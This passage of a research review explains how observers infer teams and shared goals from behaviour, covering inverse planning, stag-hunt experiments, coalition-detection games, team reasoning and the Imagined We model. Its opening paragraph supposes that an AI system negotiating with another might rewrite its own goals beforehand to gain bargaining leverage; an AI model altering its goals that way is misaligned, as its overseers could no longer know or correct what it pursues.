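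Another suggestion was that two AI systems could avoid having to trust each other by jointly building a successor whose code both can inspect, and handing their resources over to it. Ngo thinks this would work only for systems whose goals are written out explicitly. A neural network's goals are not written out, so neither party could find them by inspecting the code. Even a system with explicit goals could change them before the negotiation to strengthen its bargaining position. For example, it might make itself furious at the thought of going without cake, and then truthfully show the other side that it is furious.

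## Working out from behaviour who is acting together

An observer often has to work out who belongs to a group before asking what the group believes or wants. If three drivers at the firm phone in sick on the same Monday, the manager has to decide whether they are ill or on an unofficial strike. If it is a strike, she also has to work out which drivers are taking part and what they want.

To work out from behaviour who is acting together, researchers mostly use inverse planning, which means inferring the goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible. They developed the method for single agents and then extended it to groups.

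### One agent

In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman who walks past a Korean food truck and a Lebanese one to reach a Mexican one. An observer can infer that she knew the Mexican truck was there and that she prefers its food. If she had wanted Korean food, she would have stopped sooner.

To make this precise, the observer needs a model that runs from goals to actions. For each goal g, the model gives every action a in situation s a value Q_g(s, a), which is how well the woman can expect to do if she takes that action and then pursues g as well as she can. People don't always choose the best action, so the model makes better actions more likely instead of certain:

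P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q_g(s, a)).

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If turning left is worth 2 to her and turning right is worth 1, she turns left half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5.

The observer then runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a_1 | s_1, g) × P(a_2 | s_2, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g).

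The same method can infer beliefs. Suppose the woman walks to the corner where the Mexican truck usually parks, finds it empty, and goes back to the Korean truck. The best explanation is that she wanted Mexican food and wrongly believed the Mexican truck was there. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that uses a person's movements to infer what they believe, want and can see.

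An observer of several people can apply the method to each of them, giving each their own goal and beliefs, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does. But some actions make sense only as part of a team's plan. A hunter who stalks a stag he can't catch alone seems to be wasting his time until we notice another hunter approaching from the other side.

### Building teams from three operators

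Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, extended inverse planning to cases like this. They tested it on a stag hunt on a grid, with three hunters, two stags and two hares. The hares stay still, and catching one earns a hunter 1 point. The stags move away from nearby hunters. To catch a stag, at least two hunters must enter its square at the same moment, and they split 20 points. The game ends with the first catch.

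With two hunters, the observer only has to decide whether they are cooperating. With three, she also has to decide who is cooperating with whom, and two of them may be cooperating in order to beat the third. Shum and colleagues describe the possibilities with what they call Composable Team Hierarchies. These start from simple policies, such as moving at random, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Three operators then build more complex policies:

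- Best response takes a game with one player and returns the policy that earns that player the most.
- Joint planning takes a game with several players and treats them as one "team-agent" that controls all of them. It finds the plan with the highest total reward and returns each player's part in it.
- Replacement takes a game and the policies of some of its players, and returns a smaller game in which those players are a predictable part of the surroundings, like the stags.

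For a team J in situation s, the value of a combined move a_J is

Q^J(s, a_J) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_J) × [Σ_j R_j + γ × max Q^J(s′, a′_J)].

T is the probability that the move leads to situation s′, R_j is what member j earns from the move, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of the team's best next move. The team's goal is therefore the sum of its members' rewards, which is Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. Every hunter can see the whole grid, so the model does not cover what a team believes when its members' beliefs differ.

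Suppose hunter A is next to a hare, and he and B could catch a stag on their second move. If γ is 0.9, heading for the stag is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to the team and taking the hare is worth 1, so under the joint plan A heads for the stag. If A plans only for himself and expects B to grab a hare at once, heading for the stag is worth nothing to him, so he takes the hare next to him.

A's move is inconclusive evidence about whether he is on a team. A selfish A who expects B to go for the stag will go too, because his half of it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Gold and Sugden's objection to Bratman concerned such cases. Shum and colleagues' experiments used only hierarchies one level deep, in which a hunter outside a team expects the others to act without any strategy. A selfish hunter in the model therefore had little reason to go for the stag.

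Alternating replacement and best response in a deeper hierarchy produces exactly the level-K models that economists often use. In these models, a level-0 player ignores everyone else, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. Adding joint planning produces hierarchies that level-K models can't express. For example, B and C can plan together against A, whom they assume to be naive, while A chooses his best response to their plan.

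### From moves to teams

To infer the teams, the observer uses the formula for a single agent, with a hypothesis about the hierarchy in place of the goal. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that two hunters are a team and that they aren't. She then sees four independent moves, each of which has a probability of 0.7 if they are a team and 0.3 if they aren't. The probability that they are a team is

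0.7⁴ / (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴) = 0.2401 / 0.2482 ≈ 0.97.

The probability that the two hunters are a team is 0.70 after the first move, 0.84 after the second, 0.93 after the third and 0.97 after the fourth. If a hunter then takes a hare, which has a probability of 0.01 if the two are a team and 0.5 if they aren't, that single move lowers the probability that they are a team to 0.37.

The figure of 0.97 depends on the moves being independent once we know whether the hunters are a team. If a hunter took four steps in the same direction because he liked the path, the four steps count as one piece of evidence, and the probability should be nearer 0.70. Likewise, sick calls from three of the manager's drivers on one morning are strong evidence of a strike if illnesses are independent, but weak evidence if all three ate the same prawns on Sunday.

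Shum and colleagues designed nine scenes and compared the model's judgments with those of 37 people in the United States. In the first experiment, participants watched each scene a few moves at a time and rated at three points how likely it was that each pair of hunters was cooperating. The model's probabilities explained much of the variation in the average ratings, whether three, two or none of the hunters were working together. The model fit the ratings better when it averaged over all the hypotheses than when it used only the most likely one, which suggests that people also kept several possibilities in mind.

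The model also matched people when a single reversal by one agent led them to change their ratings. In one scene, B and C seemed to be cornering a stag until C went for a hare at the last moment. In another, A followed B towards the stag and then turned back for a hare.

In the second experiment, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The correlation between their predictions and the model's was above 0.7. A level-K model without joint planning explained significantly less of the variation.

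People and the model differed in two main ways. In one scene, people decided sooner than the model that B and C were a team. The model's judgments came closer to people's when it started with a higher probability of cooperation, so people may expect others to cooperate. People also changed their ratings more slowly than the model, whose probabilities were nearer to 0 and 1.

Because a team in these scenes could succeed only by converging on a stag, participants could have rated any hunters who moved towards the same stag as a team, without thinking about their plans. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts to make such shortcuts less useful, and they propose new scenes in which agents open doors for one another or block one another's way. They also note that their hierarchies don't easily capture dislike or punishment, which are central to Pietraszewski's theory of groups.

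### Two partners treated as one mind

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studies an observer who knows who is on the team and must infer its goal, whereas the observer in the stag hunt knows what each animal is worth and must infer the teams. A human and a robot move through a maze of locked doors. The human wants one of four coloured gems. The robot is not allowed to pick up gems, but it can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors. The human may give it an instruction at the start.

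Ying and colleagues use a group-agent model, in which the pair has a single mind. The symbol ~ means "chosen at random with these probabilities":

1. The team has a goal: g ~ P(g).
2. It forms a joint plan for that goal: π ~ P(π | g).
3. The human tells the robot part of the plan: u ~ P(u | π).
4. Both act on the plan: a_1, a_2 ~ P(a_1, a_2 | π).

If π_g is the plan for goal g, the observer's probability for each gem is then

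P(g | u, a_1, a_2) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π_g) × Π_t P(a_1,t | π_g) × P(a_2,t | π_g),

where the product runs over all the time steps so far. To find the probability of an instruction, the program lists the important things the plan requires the robot to do. It then uses the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely a person is to ask for them in those words.

The model assumes that the human and the robot already share a plan. Ying and colleagues know this is false, because the human would then have no reason to describe the plan. A more realistic model would need to represent what the robot believes about the goal, how the human chooses words to inform the robot, and what the robot infers from that choice. Ying and colleagues leave this out because they think the simpler model may give an observer nearly the same answers with much less work. They add that the robot itself could use the model,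 by inferring what "we" must want.

In one of their mazes, the human can walk straight to the green gem. The red gem is closest to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closest to a blue one. The human asks the robot to unlock the blue door. This nearly rules out the green gem, which the human can reach without help, and makes the red gem unlikely, so the yellow and blue gems each have a probability of about one half. The robot does the same thing whichever of these two the human wants, so the observer has to wait and see where the human goes.

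Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the model did not use the instructions that people had seen, the correlation fell to 0.87. Before anyone had moved, people who had seen the instructions gave the right gem a probability of 0.51 on average, compared with 0.23 for those who hadn't. By the end, the average was above 0.9 in both groups.

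These results support the simplification for teams whose members understand each other. But if the robot mishears "blue" and sets off for the red door, the model can't represent the misunderstanding, because it treats the team as a single mind. It has to explain the robot's move as a random error or as evidence that the team wants the red gem. An observer who modelled each member separately would predict that the human will correct the robot. Ying and colleagues found that the model's inferences could also go wrong without a misunderstanding, when the human stood idle for a few extra steps.

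### Listening to a team at work

An older line of research tracks what a known team is doing at each moment. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) followed a team of 11 to 20 programs, spread across the United States, that worked together on a simulated evacuation. Some flew helicopters, and others planned routes or looked up threats. If 11 of them had regularly reported their status, they would have sent about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. The researchers instead wrote Overseer, a program that listened to the roughly 100 messages the members already sent one another. Together, the members changed what they were doing 20 times for every message Overseer heard.

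The developers of Overseer, a system for monitoring teams, first tracked each team member separately, using only the messages it sent. The average accuracy was below 4%, since a member that sends nothing for several minutes could be at almost any stage of the mission. The developers then assumed team coherence, meaning that members agree on which joint plan they are carrying out. If one transport helicopter announces that it has begun transporting, Overseer infers that the other transport helicopters have too. It also infers that the escorts have begun escorting, because both jobs belong to the same larger plan.

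Overseer can also draw inferences from silence. If someone always announces the end of a flight and nobody has done so, the team is still flying. Overseer can infer this without identifying which member would make the announcement. This works because the members follow a rule much like Cohen and Levesque's, under which a member that privately learns that a joint plan is over tells the others.

With this knowledge of how the team works, average accuracy rose to 84%, with a best case of 97%. People new to the task scored about 60%, and human experts did about as well as Overseer.

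Assuming that the members agree also makes the calculation much easier. The evacuation had about 40 team plans. If each of 11 members could be carrying out any of them, there would be 40¹¹, or about 4 × 10¹⁷, combinations. Agreement reduces this to about 40, so Overseer keeps one record of the plan for the whole team.

The drawback is that Overseer can represent a split only between subteams that the team's designers defined in advance. If two transport helicopters miss an order that the others obey, none of its hypotheses fits. Kaminka and colleagues accept this because the team stays together most of the time, though they think a program like theirs might still detect that something had gone wrong. They also gave Overseer the team's structure and list of plans, and assumed that the team's messages were honest. A firm watching a union, or an army watching an enemy alliance, has none of these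 advantages.

### How many possible teams there are

An observer who doesn't know the teams has many more possibilities to consider. Three agents can divide into teams in five ways: all together, all separate, or two together with any one of the three left out. Four agents can divide in 15 ways, ten in 115,975 and twenty in about 52 trillion. For each division, the observer also has to consider what each team might want. Shum and colleagues acknowledge that their method scales poorly with the number of agents. They suggest that people narrow the possibilities using visible cues such as dress and language, at the risk of bias.

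These counts assume that each agent is on exactly one team. But Ben can belong to the union, to a car pool with the manager and to a political party that most of his colleagues dislike. Three agents can form four different groups of two or more. Any combination of these groups may exist, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities instead of five. Ten agents can form 1,013 such groups, which makes 2¹⁰¹³ possibilities, a number with 305 digits. No program can check them all, so an observer has to decide in advance which groups are worth considering.

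Alliances can also change, but the updating formula assumes that they don't. Suppose two hunters make 20 moves that fit a team, with the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 as before, and then fall out. An observer using the formula needs 20 contrary moves to get back to even odds. A simple remedy is to assume that before every move there is a 5% chance that the team has broken up, or that a new one has formed. The probability of a team then never rises much above 0.96, and three contrary moves bring it below one half. This observer notices a betrayal sooner, but she is also more likely to mistake a few clumsy moves for one.

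### Designing a test

*Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2023) shows how an observer can find hidden coalitions by choosing which games the agents play. A taxi app that suspects certain drivers of logging off together to push up fares, for example, can choose the terms it offers them. One of the paper's games is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Separate players will both defect, but partners who secretly pool their winnings will both cooperate, because that gives them a total of 6, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do.

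Testing 100 agents in pairs would take 4,950 games. Xu, Ling and Fang's method takes fewer than 1,000, because one agent can play the dilemma with many others at once. If the outcome shows that it has a partner among them, the observer keeps halving the group until only the partner is left. The method assumes that the observer learns only whether anybody departed from a suggested way of playing. If she can see which agents want to depart from it, she can run the searches for all the agents at the same time. Xu, Feng and Fang (2024) prove in *Deviate or Not* that log₂ n + 2 games are then enough for n agents, so 100 agents need eight.

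Both results assume that coalitions don't overlap, that their members pool everything they win, and that they play each test game to win it. A coalition that knew about the test could avoid detection by defecting.

Friendship could also be mistaken for a coalition. In the 2024 paper's basic game, one player can give up 1 so that another gains 2. If the two are in a coalition, the first player makes the gift because they gain 1 between them. But in Qi and colleagues' formula, anyone who puts a weight of more than one half on the other's welfare also makes the gift. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does without coalitions and instead estimates what each agent wants for itself and how altruistic it is. The method can combine observations from several groups, which should help to separate the two explanations, since a generous agent will help whoever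 is there, while a coalition member will help only its partners.

### Recent work on small teams

Two drones that fly towards neighbouring buildings may be surveying the area together, doing separate jobs or coordinating an attack. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi give this example in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (2026), where they try to infer the teams and their goals at the same time. In their test, four agents work in two hidden pairs, and each pair stacks its own seven blocks. The agents can be assigned to the two sets of blocks in six ways, and each pair has 1,092 possible goals, so the observer has 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 hypotheses to compare after every move.

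Thomas and colleagues trained a neural network to act as a member of any given team with any given goal. They use it to estimate how likely each observed move would be under each hypothesis, which consists of a division into teams and a goal for each team. A hypothesis's score is the sum of its teams' scores, so the highest score a given division can reach is the sum of each team's score for its highest-scoring goal. If this sum is too low, the program can discard the division without checking more than a million combinations of goals.

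By the last move, the program had to build only 10 complete hypotheses, and it gave the same answer as an exhaustive search. The total running time fell less sharply, to between a third and two-fifths of what it had been, because the program still had to score many pairings of a team with a goal.

The program identified the right teams and goals in every trial, though there were only five trials at each of four levels of random noise. On average it knew the teams after 1.6 moves. Identifying the teams may have been easy, because an agent reveals its team as soon as it touches one of that team's blocks. Identifying the goals as well took an average of 6.4 to 7.2 moves, in trials that lasted 7.0 to 8.4, so the teams had nearly finished by then.

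The shortcut also requires that one team's score never depend on another team's goal, so it doesn't cover cases where two hunters cooperate to stop a third from getting his stag. Thomas and colleagues leave larger teams, shared resources and incomplete observations to future work.

Chen and colleagues have made progress in a different direction, by applying inverse planning to everyday stories instead of grids. Their stories are about pairs, which they model as a single "we-agent". If two people bite into the same burrito, an observer may conclude that they are close, that they are very hungry or that there is no knife nearby. To weigh up these explanations, the model gives each action a cost:

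cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Here I is the intimacy of the relationship, from 0 to 1, risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, and γ (unrelated to the hunters' discount) sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. If the risk is 4 and γ is 1, the discomfort of sharing the burrito is 1 for a couple with I = 0.75 and 3 for colleagues with I = 0.25. An observer who knows that the two people sharing are colleagues should therefore infer that they wanted the burrito badly. A language model generates alternative actions for the pair and scores each option.

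In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with people's average judgments. A version without relationships did not capture how relationships changed people's inferences. Chen and colleagues say that treating the pair as one planner leaves out how two people reach an understanding or repair one. They also say that the model may need separate beliefs for each person when one takes part reluctantly or without consent. The experiments don't test whether the model can tell if two people are acting together, because every story is about a pair who are.

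Researchers have studied larger groups mainly in games with hidden teams, such as Avalon, where a few traitors try to pass as loyal players. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) describes DeepRole, a program that deduces who is on which side and has beaten human players. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) combines this kind of inference with a language model that interprets what the players say, and *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains language models to make the inference themselves. *RecBayes* (2025) addresses a cooperative problem, in which a newcomer has to recognise which of several known teams it has joined so that it can help.

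Traitors lie, so these programs can't rely on honest messages as Overseer does. But they can use the rules, which fix the number of traitors. With two traitors among six players, there are only 15 possible pairs, and a failed mission rules out every pair in which neither player took part. The manager with three absent drivers, by contrast, doesn't know how many of them, if any, are on strike.

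## Cooperating by reasoning about what "we" want

Unlike the manager, each of the three absent drivers had to decide whether to phone in sick before he knew what the other two would do, and his decision helped settle whether there was a strike at all. When a member of a group asks "what are we doing?", his answer partly creates the fact about the group that an observer like the manager is trying to discover.

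### The Hi-Lo game

The simplest version of the problem is a game called Hi-Lo. Ana and Ben each choose High or Low without talking to each other. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. High seems obviously right, but it is surprisingly hard to derive from the usual rules of individual choice.

Those rules tell each player to choose a best response to what she expects the other player to do. Suppose Ana thinks Ben will choose High with probability p. High is worth 2p to her and Low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose High if p is above 1/3. But what Ben does depends on what he expects from her, which depends on what he thinks she expects from him, and so on. If each is sure that the other will choose Low, then Low is the best response for both, so they can both follow the rules and still get only half of what they could have had.

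Generosity doesn't help Ana and Ben coordinate on High. If each cares about the other's winnings as much as their own, matching on High is worth 4 to each and matching on Low is worth 2, and Low is still the best response to Low. They already want the same outcome, but neither has a reason to expect the other to aim for it.

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve the game by team reasoning. Ana asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what Ben will do?" She compares the four possible pairs of choices, sees that High and High is the best, and chooses High. She doesn't have to predict Ben's choice first, because each pair she compares already includes a choice for him. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes the same steps for a group of any size. The members think of themselves as one agent, and each asks how that agent should reason and what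 it might decide. Shum and colleagues' joint-planning operator makes the same calculation, but on behalf of an observer.

### When to think as "we"

Some economists think Hi-Lo can be explained without team reasoning. If Ana has no idea what Ben will do and gives each of his options a probability of one half, she should choose High, because its expected payoff is 1/2 and Low's is 1/3. Anyone who expects her to reason like this should choose High too. This is the level-K model again, with a level-0 player who picks at random. Defenders of team reasoning reply that the model gets the right answer only by assuming that the level-0 player chooses for no reason. If he picks the first option on the page, and that option is Low, every player above him picks Low too.

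A harder objection concerns when to adopt the "we" frame. Suppose Ana adopts it because she expects to earn more that way. She will earn more only if Ben chooses High, so she still has to predict his choice. She therefore faces the original problem again when choosing between the two ways of thinking.

Bacharach's answer was that people don't choose the frame. Ana comes to see the situation as a problem for "us", and is more likely to do so when she notices that she and Ben could do well together and might fail if each reasoned alone. For Sugden, Ana has reason to play her part only if she has some assurance that Ben is reasoning the same way, perhaps because people around them usually do. Bacharach's answer may be enough for an observer to predict what Ana will do, but Ana can't use it to decide whether she ought to see things that way. She can use Sugden's, but then she has to rely on expectations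 about Ben, which team reasoning was meant to replace.

*Contractualist Moral Cognition* describes a similar distinction by Raimo Tuomela, between thinking in the "I-mode", as a private person, and in the "we-mode". The choice between them matters more when interests conflict. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator loses 1. Bacharach asked what a team should tell its members to do when it can't count on everyone to think as a member. Suppose each player does so with probability ω, independently of the other, and defects if not. If the team's rule is to cooperate, the expected total is

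ω² × 6 + 2ω(1 − ω) × 3 + (1 − ω)² × 4 = 4 − 2ω + 4ω².

If the rule is to defect, the total is 4. Cooperating is therefore better for the team only when ω is above one half.

Even then, Ana could gain by defecting. A defender of team reasoning will say that someone who defects for this reason has stopped reasoning as a team member, and a critic will answer that a sensible person would do exactly that. Team reasoning also needs a way to decide what "we" want when the members want different things. The calculation above adds up their winnings. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* discusses an alternative called virtual bargaining, in which people ask what they would agree to if they could talk it over.

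Team reasoning can fail to settle what each person should do, even when their interests coincide. If Ana and Ben have two options that are both worth 2 when they match, asking "what should we do?" lets them conclude that they should match, but not on which option. Three hunters choosing between two equally good stags have the same problem.

### One controller, imagined three times

The Imagined We model, developed by Tao Gao's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues at Zhejiang University, is a way for agents to settle on one of several equally good goals without talking. Each agent imagines a single mind that controls all the bodies in the group. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) gives this mind joint beliefs and desires, and makes the probability of each joint intention depend on both.

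Nobody supposes that this mind exists. It exists only in each member's imagination, and each may imagine it slightly differently.

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, apply the model to hunters who can all see the whole field, so the only thing in doubt is which stag "we" are after. At every moment, each hunter goes through three steps:

1. She has a probability for each stag being the group's goal, and draws one stag at random using those probabilities.
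2. She works out how a single controller would move all the hunters to catch that stag, and makes her own part of the move.
3. She sees what everyone actually did and updates her probabilities, using P(g | a_1, a_2, a_3) ∝ P(a_1, a_2, a_3 | s, g) × P(g), where g is the stag, s is the situation and the a's are the three hunters' moves.

In the third step, the hunter does the same inverse planning as an outside observer, but also counts her own move as evidence. Even if she went left only because of a random draw, she and the others now have one more reason to think that "we" want the left stag.

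Suppose Red, Green and Blue hunt two stags, and a hunter's move goes towards the group's stag with probability 0.7 and towards the other with probability 0.3. All three hunters start at 50%. By chance, Red and Green draw the left stag and Blue draws the right. Each hunter's probability for the left stag is now

0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.147 / 0.210 = 0.7.

Like the others, Blue assigns the left stag a probability of 0.7, though he went right himself. On the next draw, each hunter is more likely to pick the left stag. If all three do, the probability they assign to it rises to about 0.97, and a target first favored by chance becomes their shared plan.

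The hunters can also start out disagreeing. Suppose Red and Green give the left stag a probability of 0.7 and Blue gives it 0.2. If Red and Green keep going left and Blue keeps going right, Blue's probability for the left stag after each round is 0.37, 0.58, 0.76 and 0.88. All three see the same moves and interpret them with the same model, so the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, and enough evidence outweighs any difference in their starting beliefs. Once Blue changes direction, they agree faster, because his moves now support the left stag too.

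This is why a private "we" can be enough for the hunters to cooperate. They only have to end up with the same goal, even if the group had none to begin with. When one hunter acts on her guess about the goal, she gives the others more reason to guess the same. The process could still fail if the hunters saw different things or disagreed about what chasing a particular stag looks like.

Signals can help when group members know different things. *Imagined We* (Zhao, 2023) describes a game in which only one of two partners knows which object they need to reach. This partner can walk to it or name a single feature, such as its colour or shape, and the other has to work out which object "we" want. The Imagined We model did better under uncertainty than the models it was compared with, without long chains of reasoning like "she thinks that I think".

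### Three hunters and up to four stags

Tang and colleagues first tested the hunting model against 11 teams of three students. Each student steered a coloured disc on a separate screen, and each team played 20 trials with one stag, 20 with two and 20 with four. The stags were faster than the hunters, so the hunters had to keep chasing the same one to do well. The team earned a point whenever any hunter touched a stag.

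The comparison model, called Reward Sharing, used hunters that learned by trial and error and all received the team's points. Tang and colleagues trained them with an algorithm called MADDPG, in which each hunter learns to anticipate the others' moves but does not infer what the group intends.

| | Human teams | Imagined We teams | Reward Sharing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as the number of stags rises | Higher with four | No significant change | Falls at each step |
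| Variation in score explained by the number of stags | 31% | 7% | 86% |
| Share of touches lasting three or more time steps (two or four stags) | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| How widely touches were spread over two stags | Middle | Least | Most |
| How widely touches were spread over four stags | More | More | Least |

A long touch is a sign that the hunters have cornered the stag rather than just brushed against it. Nobody had told the students to aim for this, and the models hadn't learned to.

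The last row doesn't fit well with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the Reward Sharing hunters were much less consistent about their goal. With four stags, these hunters' touches were the most concentrated, possibly because they made few of them. A team that makes only one touch has a perfectly concentrated record, however scattered its hunters were. If so, we can't learn much about commitment from this measure when a team is doing badly.

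The latest version of the study, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), varied the speed of the prey as well as their number, and recorded catches separately from touches. Unlike Reward Sharing teams, human and Imagined We teams kept performing well by settling on a single prey, however many there were and however fast they moved. In an example record from the published data, three hunters faced four prey. They touched one of them 118 times and the others 3, 5 and 2 times, and made all 15 of their catches on the one they touched most.

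In a second experiment, people watched hunts and rated how much each hunter had contributed. They gave high ratings to every member of the human and Imagined We teams, including those who were far from the prey when the team caught it. This suggests that the distant hunters were blocking escape routes rather than lagging behind.

### Mixed teams

In 2022, Tang and colleagues tested mixed teams by replaying recordings of human hunts with one person's disc replaced by a model. With both two and four stags, the team's pattern of touches stayed much closer to the original with an Imagined We hunter than with a Reward Sharing hunter. But the recorded humans couldn't respond to their new partner, and the recorded stags couldn't run away from it. So the test showed that the model could follow a human team's choice of stag, but it didn't show whether the model and the humans could choose a stag together.

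In the third experiment of the 2025 study, people played live games with the models. According to *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, teams of humans and Imagined We hunters hunted as well as all-human teams, and the people felt as good about the teamwork. Each additional Reward Sharing hunter worsened both the team's hunting and how people felt about the teamwork.

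Two recordings from the study show how this happened. In one, an Imagined We hunter followed one human's prey, then switched to another just as the second human came over to join them. The three still converged on the same prey. In the other, two humans chased one prey while a Reward Sharing hunter kept chasing a different one. Eventually one of the humans gave up on her partner's prey, and all three split up. A member who ignores what the group is doing can break up a commitment between the others.

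### Was the comparison fair?

Tang and colleagues trained a new set of Reward Sharing hunters for each number of stags, which gave them one advantage over the Imagined We hunters. The Imagined We hunters used a policy trained on one stag and added the inference about which stag to chase. With a single stag, the two models are identical, so poor chasing skills can't explain the difference.

But the Imagined We hunters had the most important part of the solution built in, because they assume that the group has exactly one goal. The Reward Sharing hunters had to learn to chase one stag at a time. Tang and colleagues say that this is the best way to earn points, so hunters who had fully learned to maximise the shared reward would have done it too. Zhao reports that the Reward Sharing hunters instead turned to whichever prey was nearest. Their particular learning method failed on a hard problem,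 and a better method or more training might have succeeded.

The artificial predators in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* learned to collaborate by trial and error alone, with nothing resembling theory of mind. Whether they collaborated depended on how well they could hunt alone and on whether they shared the reward. They had only one prey to chase, though, so they never had to agree on a target. The result also bears on Tang and colleagues' view that shared intentions explain why humans hunt more cooperatively than other animals. But *Cooperation, cognition, and the elusive role of joint agency* points out that many other species hunt in groups, and good coordination doesn't by itself show that the hunters have a "we" in mind.

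The study also lacks a comparison that would show whether the "we" matters. Unlike Reward Sharing hunters, Imagined We hunters both infer intentions during the hunt and attribute those intentions to a single group mind. Inferring the intentions of individual partners is already useful. In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) gave some agents in a cooperative game the ability to infer others' intentions. Teams with such agents did significantly better, whether their partners were people, similar agents or agents without this ability. A hunter that worked out each partner's target separately and joined the majority might do as well as one that imagined a group mind. The study can't rule this out because it compares Imagined We hunters only with hunters that infer nothing.

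The experiments do show that a shared reward doesn't guarantee a shared goal. Hunters who share a reward are in the same position as Ana and Ben in Hi-Lo, who want the same thing but still need a way to settle on it.

### When moving has a price

In the hunts with several prey, running about cost the hunters nothing. Zhao also describes experiments, again with hunters trained by MADDPG, in which each hunter paid for its own effort. The reward for a catch depended on how close each hunter was to the kill:

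R_i ∝ (d_i + 1 − k)^(−s),

where d_i is hunter i's distance from the kill, k is the smallest possible distance between two agents and s measures selfishness. If s is 0, everyone gets the same. If s is 2, a hunter one unit further away than the nearest possible position gets a quarter as much as a hunter in that position.

Hunters who shared equally stopped catching anything once the penalty for effort reached 0.01, the second-lowest nonzero value tested. The most selfish hunters went on hunting well even at the highest penalty. To see why equal sharing failed, suppose that running carries a penalty of 0.1 for the runner and brings the team 0.2 more catches on average. Running is worthwhile for the team, but with three hunters sharing equally, the runner's share of the gain is only 0.067, less than her penalty, so she stays where she is and leaves the running to the others.

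Commitment is supposed to prevent this, and Tang and colleagues cite evidence that it does so in children. Three-year-olds who had already received their share of a joint reward kept working until their partner had received theirs, whereas chimpanzees stopped helping once they had their own. However, the Imagined We hunters didn't take part in the experiments where effort was penalized, and their model assumes that everyone is willing to cooperate. "Commitment" in the model also means less than it does for Gilbert. If a hunter wanders off, the others treat her departure as evidence that "we" may want something else, rather than calling her back.

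### Whether to join in or split up

The human teams scored more with four stags than with two, but the Imagined We teams didn't. Tang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes left two hunters to hold a cornered stag and sent the third after another. The Imagined We model can't do this, because it always treats the three hunters as one group with one target.

Sarah Wu, Rose Wang and colleagues had already studied this kind of flexibility in *Too Many Cooks* (2021). Their agents share a kitchen and prepare dishes by doing smaller jobs, such as chopping a tomato, putting it on a plate and delivering it. Two cooks should sometimes do a job together and sometimes do different jobs at the same time. They have to coordinate without talking, and they can get in each other's way.

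In this method, called Bayesian Delegation, each cook keeps a probability for every possible allocation of cooks to jobs. Suppose Ana and Ben need to chop a tomato and fetch a plate. Ana starts by giving higher probability to allocations that get more done, and then sees Ben walk towards the plates. She thinks he would do this 80% of the time if the plate were his job and 20% of the time if the tomato were.

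| Allocation | Before Ben moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chops, Ben fetches the plate | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Both fetch the plate | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Ana fetches the plate, Ben chops | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Both chop | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Ana picks the most likely allocation and starts chopping. If a counter divides the kitchen, with the tomatoes on Ben's side and the knife on hers, neither cook can chop the tomatoes alone. Ana then rules out the allocations that give that job to one cook, and waits at the counter for Ben to pass her a tomato.

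When two cooks share a job, they plan like the Imagined We hunters. Each imagines a single planner controlling them both, then carries out their own part. Cooks with different jobs predict each other's movements and plan around them. Ana's "we" therefore includes only the cooks working on her current job, and it can change from moment to moment.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, teams using Bayesian Delegation finished more of the work, faster and with fewer wasted movements, than teams that lacked one of its abilities, such as updating beliefs about who was doing what or working together on a single job. Cooks using Bayesian Delegation also did better than the alternatives when their partner used a different method. People who watched the kitchens and judged who was working on what gave answers similar to the model's.

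The cooks' task is easier than the drivers' in one way. The cooks all want the same dishes and know the full list of jobs, so Ana never has to work out whether Ben would rather let her do the cooking.

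## Bargaining with a coalition as a single party

A union and an employer have to bargain because they want different things and either can refuse a deal, whereas two cooks who want the same dishes only have to divide the work. The workers can bargain one by one or as a single party. In some of the simplest cases, bargaining theory predicts that they are weaker as a single party, contrary to what most people assume.

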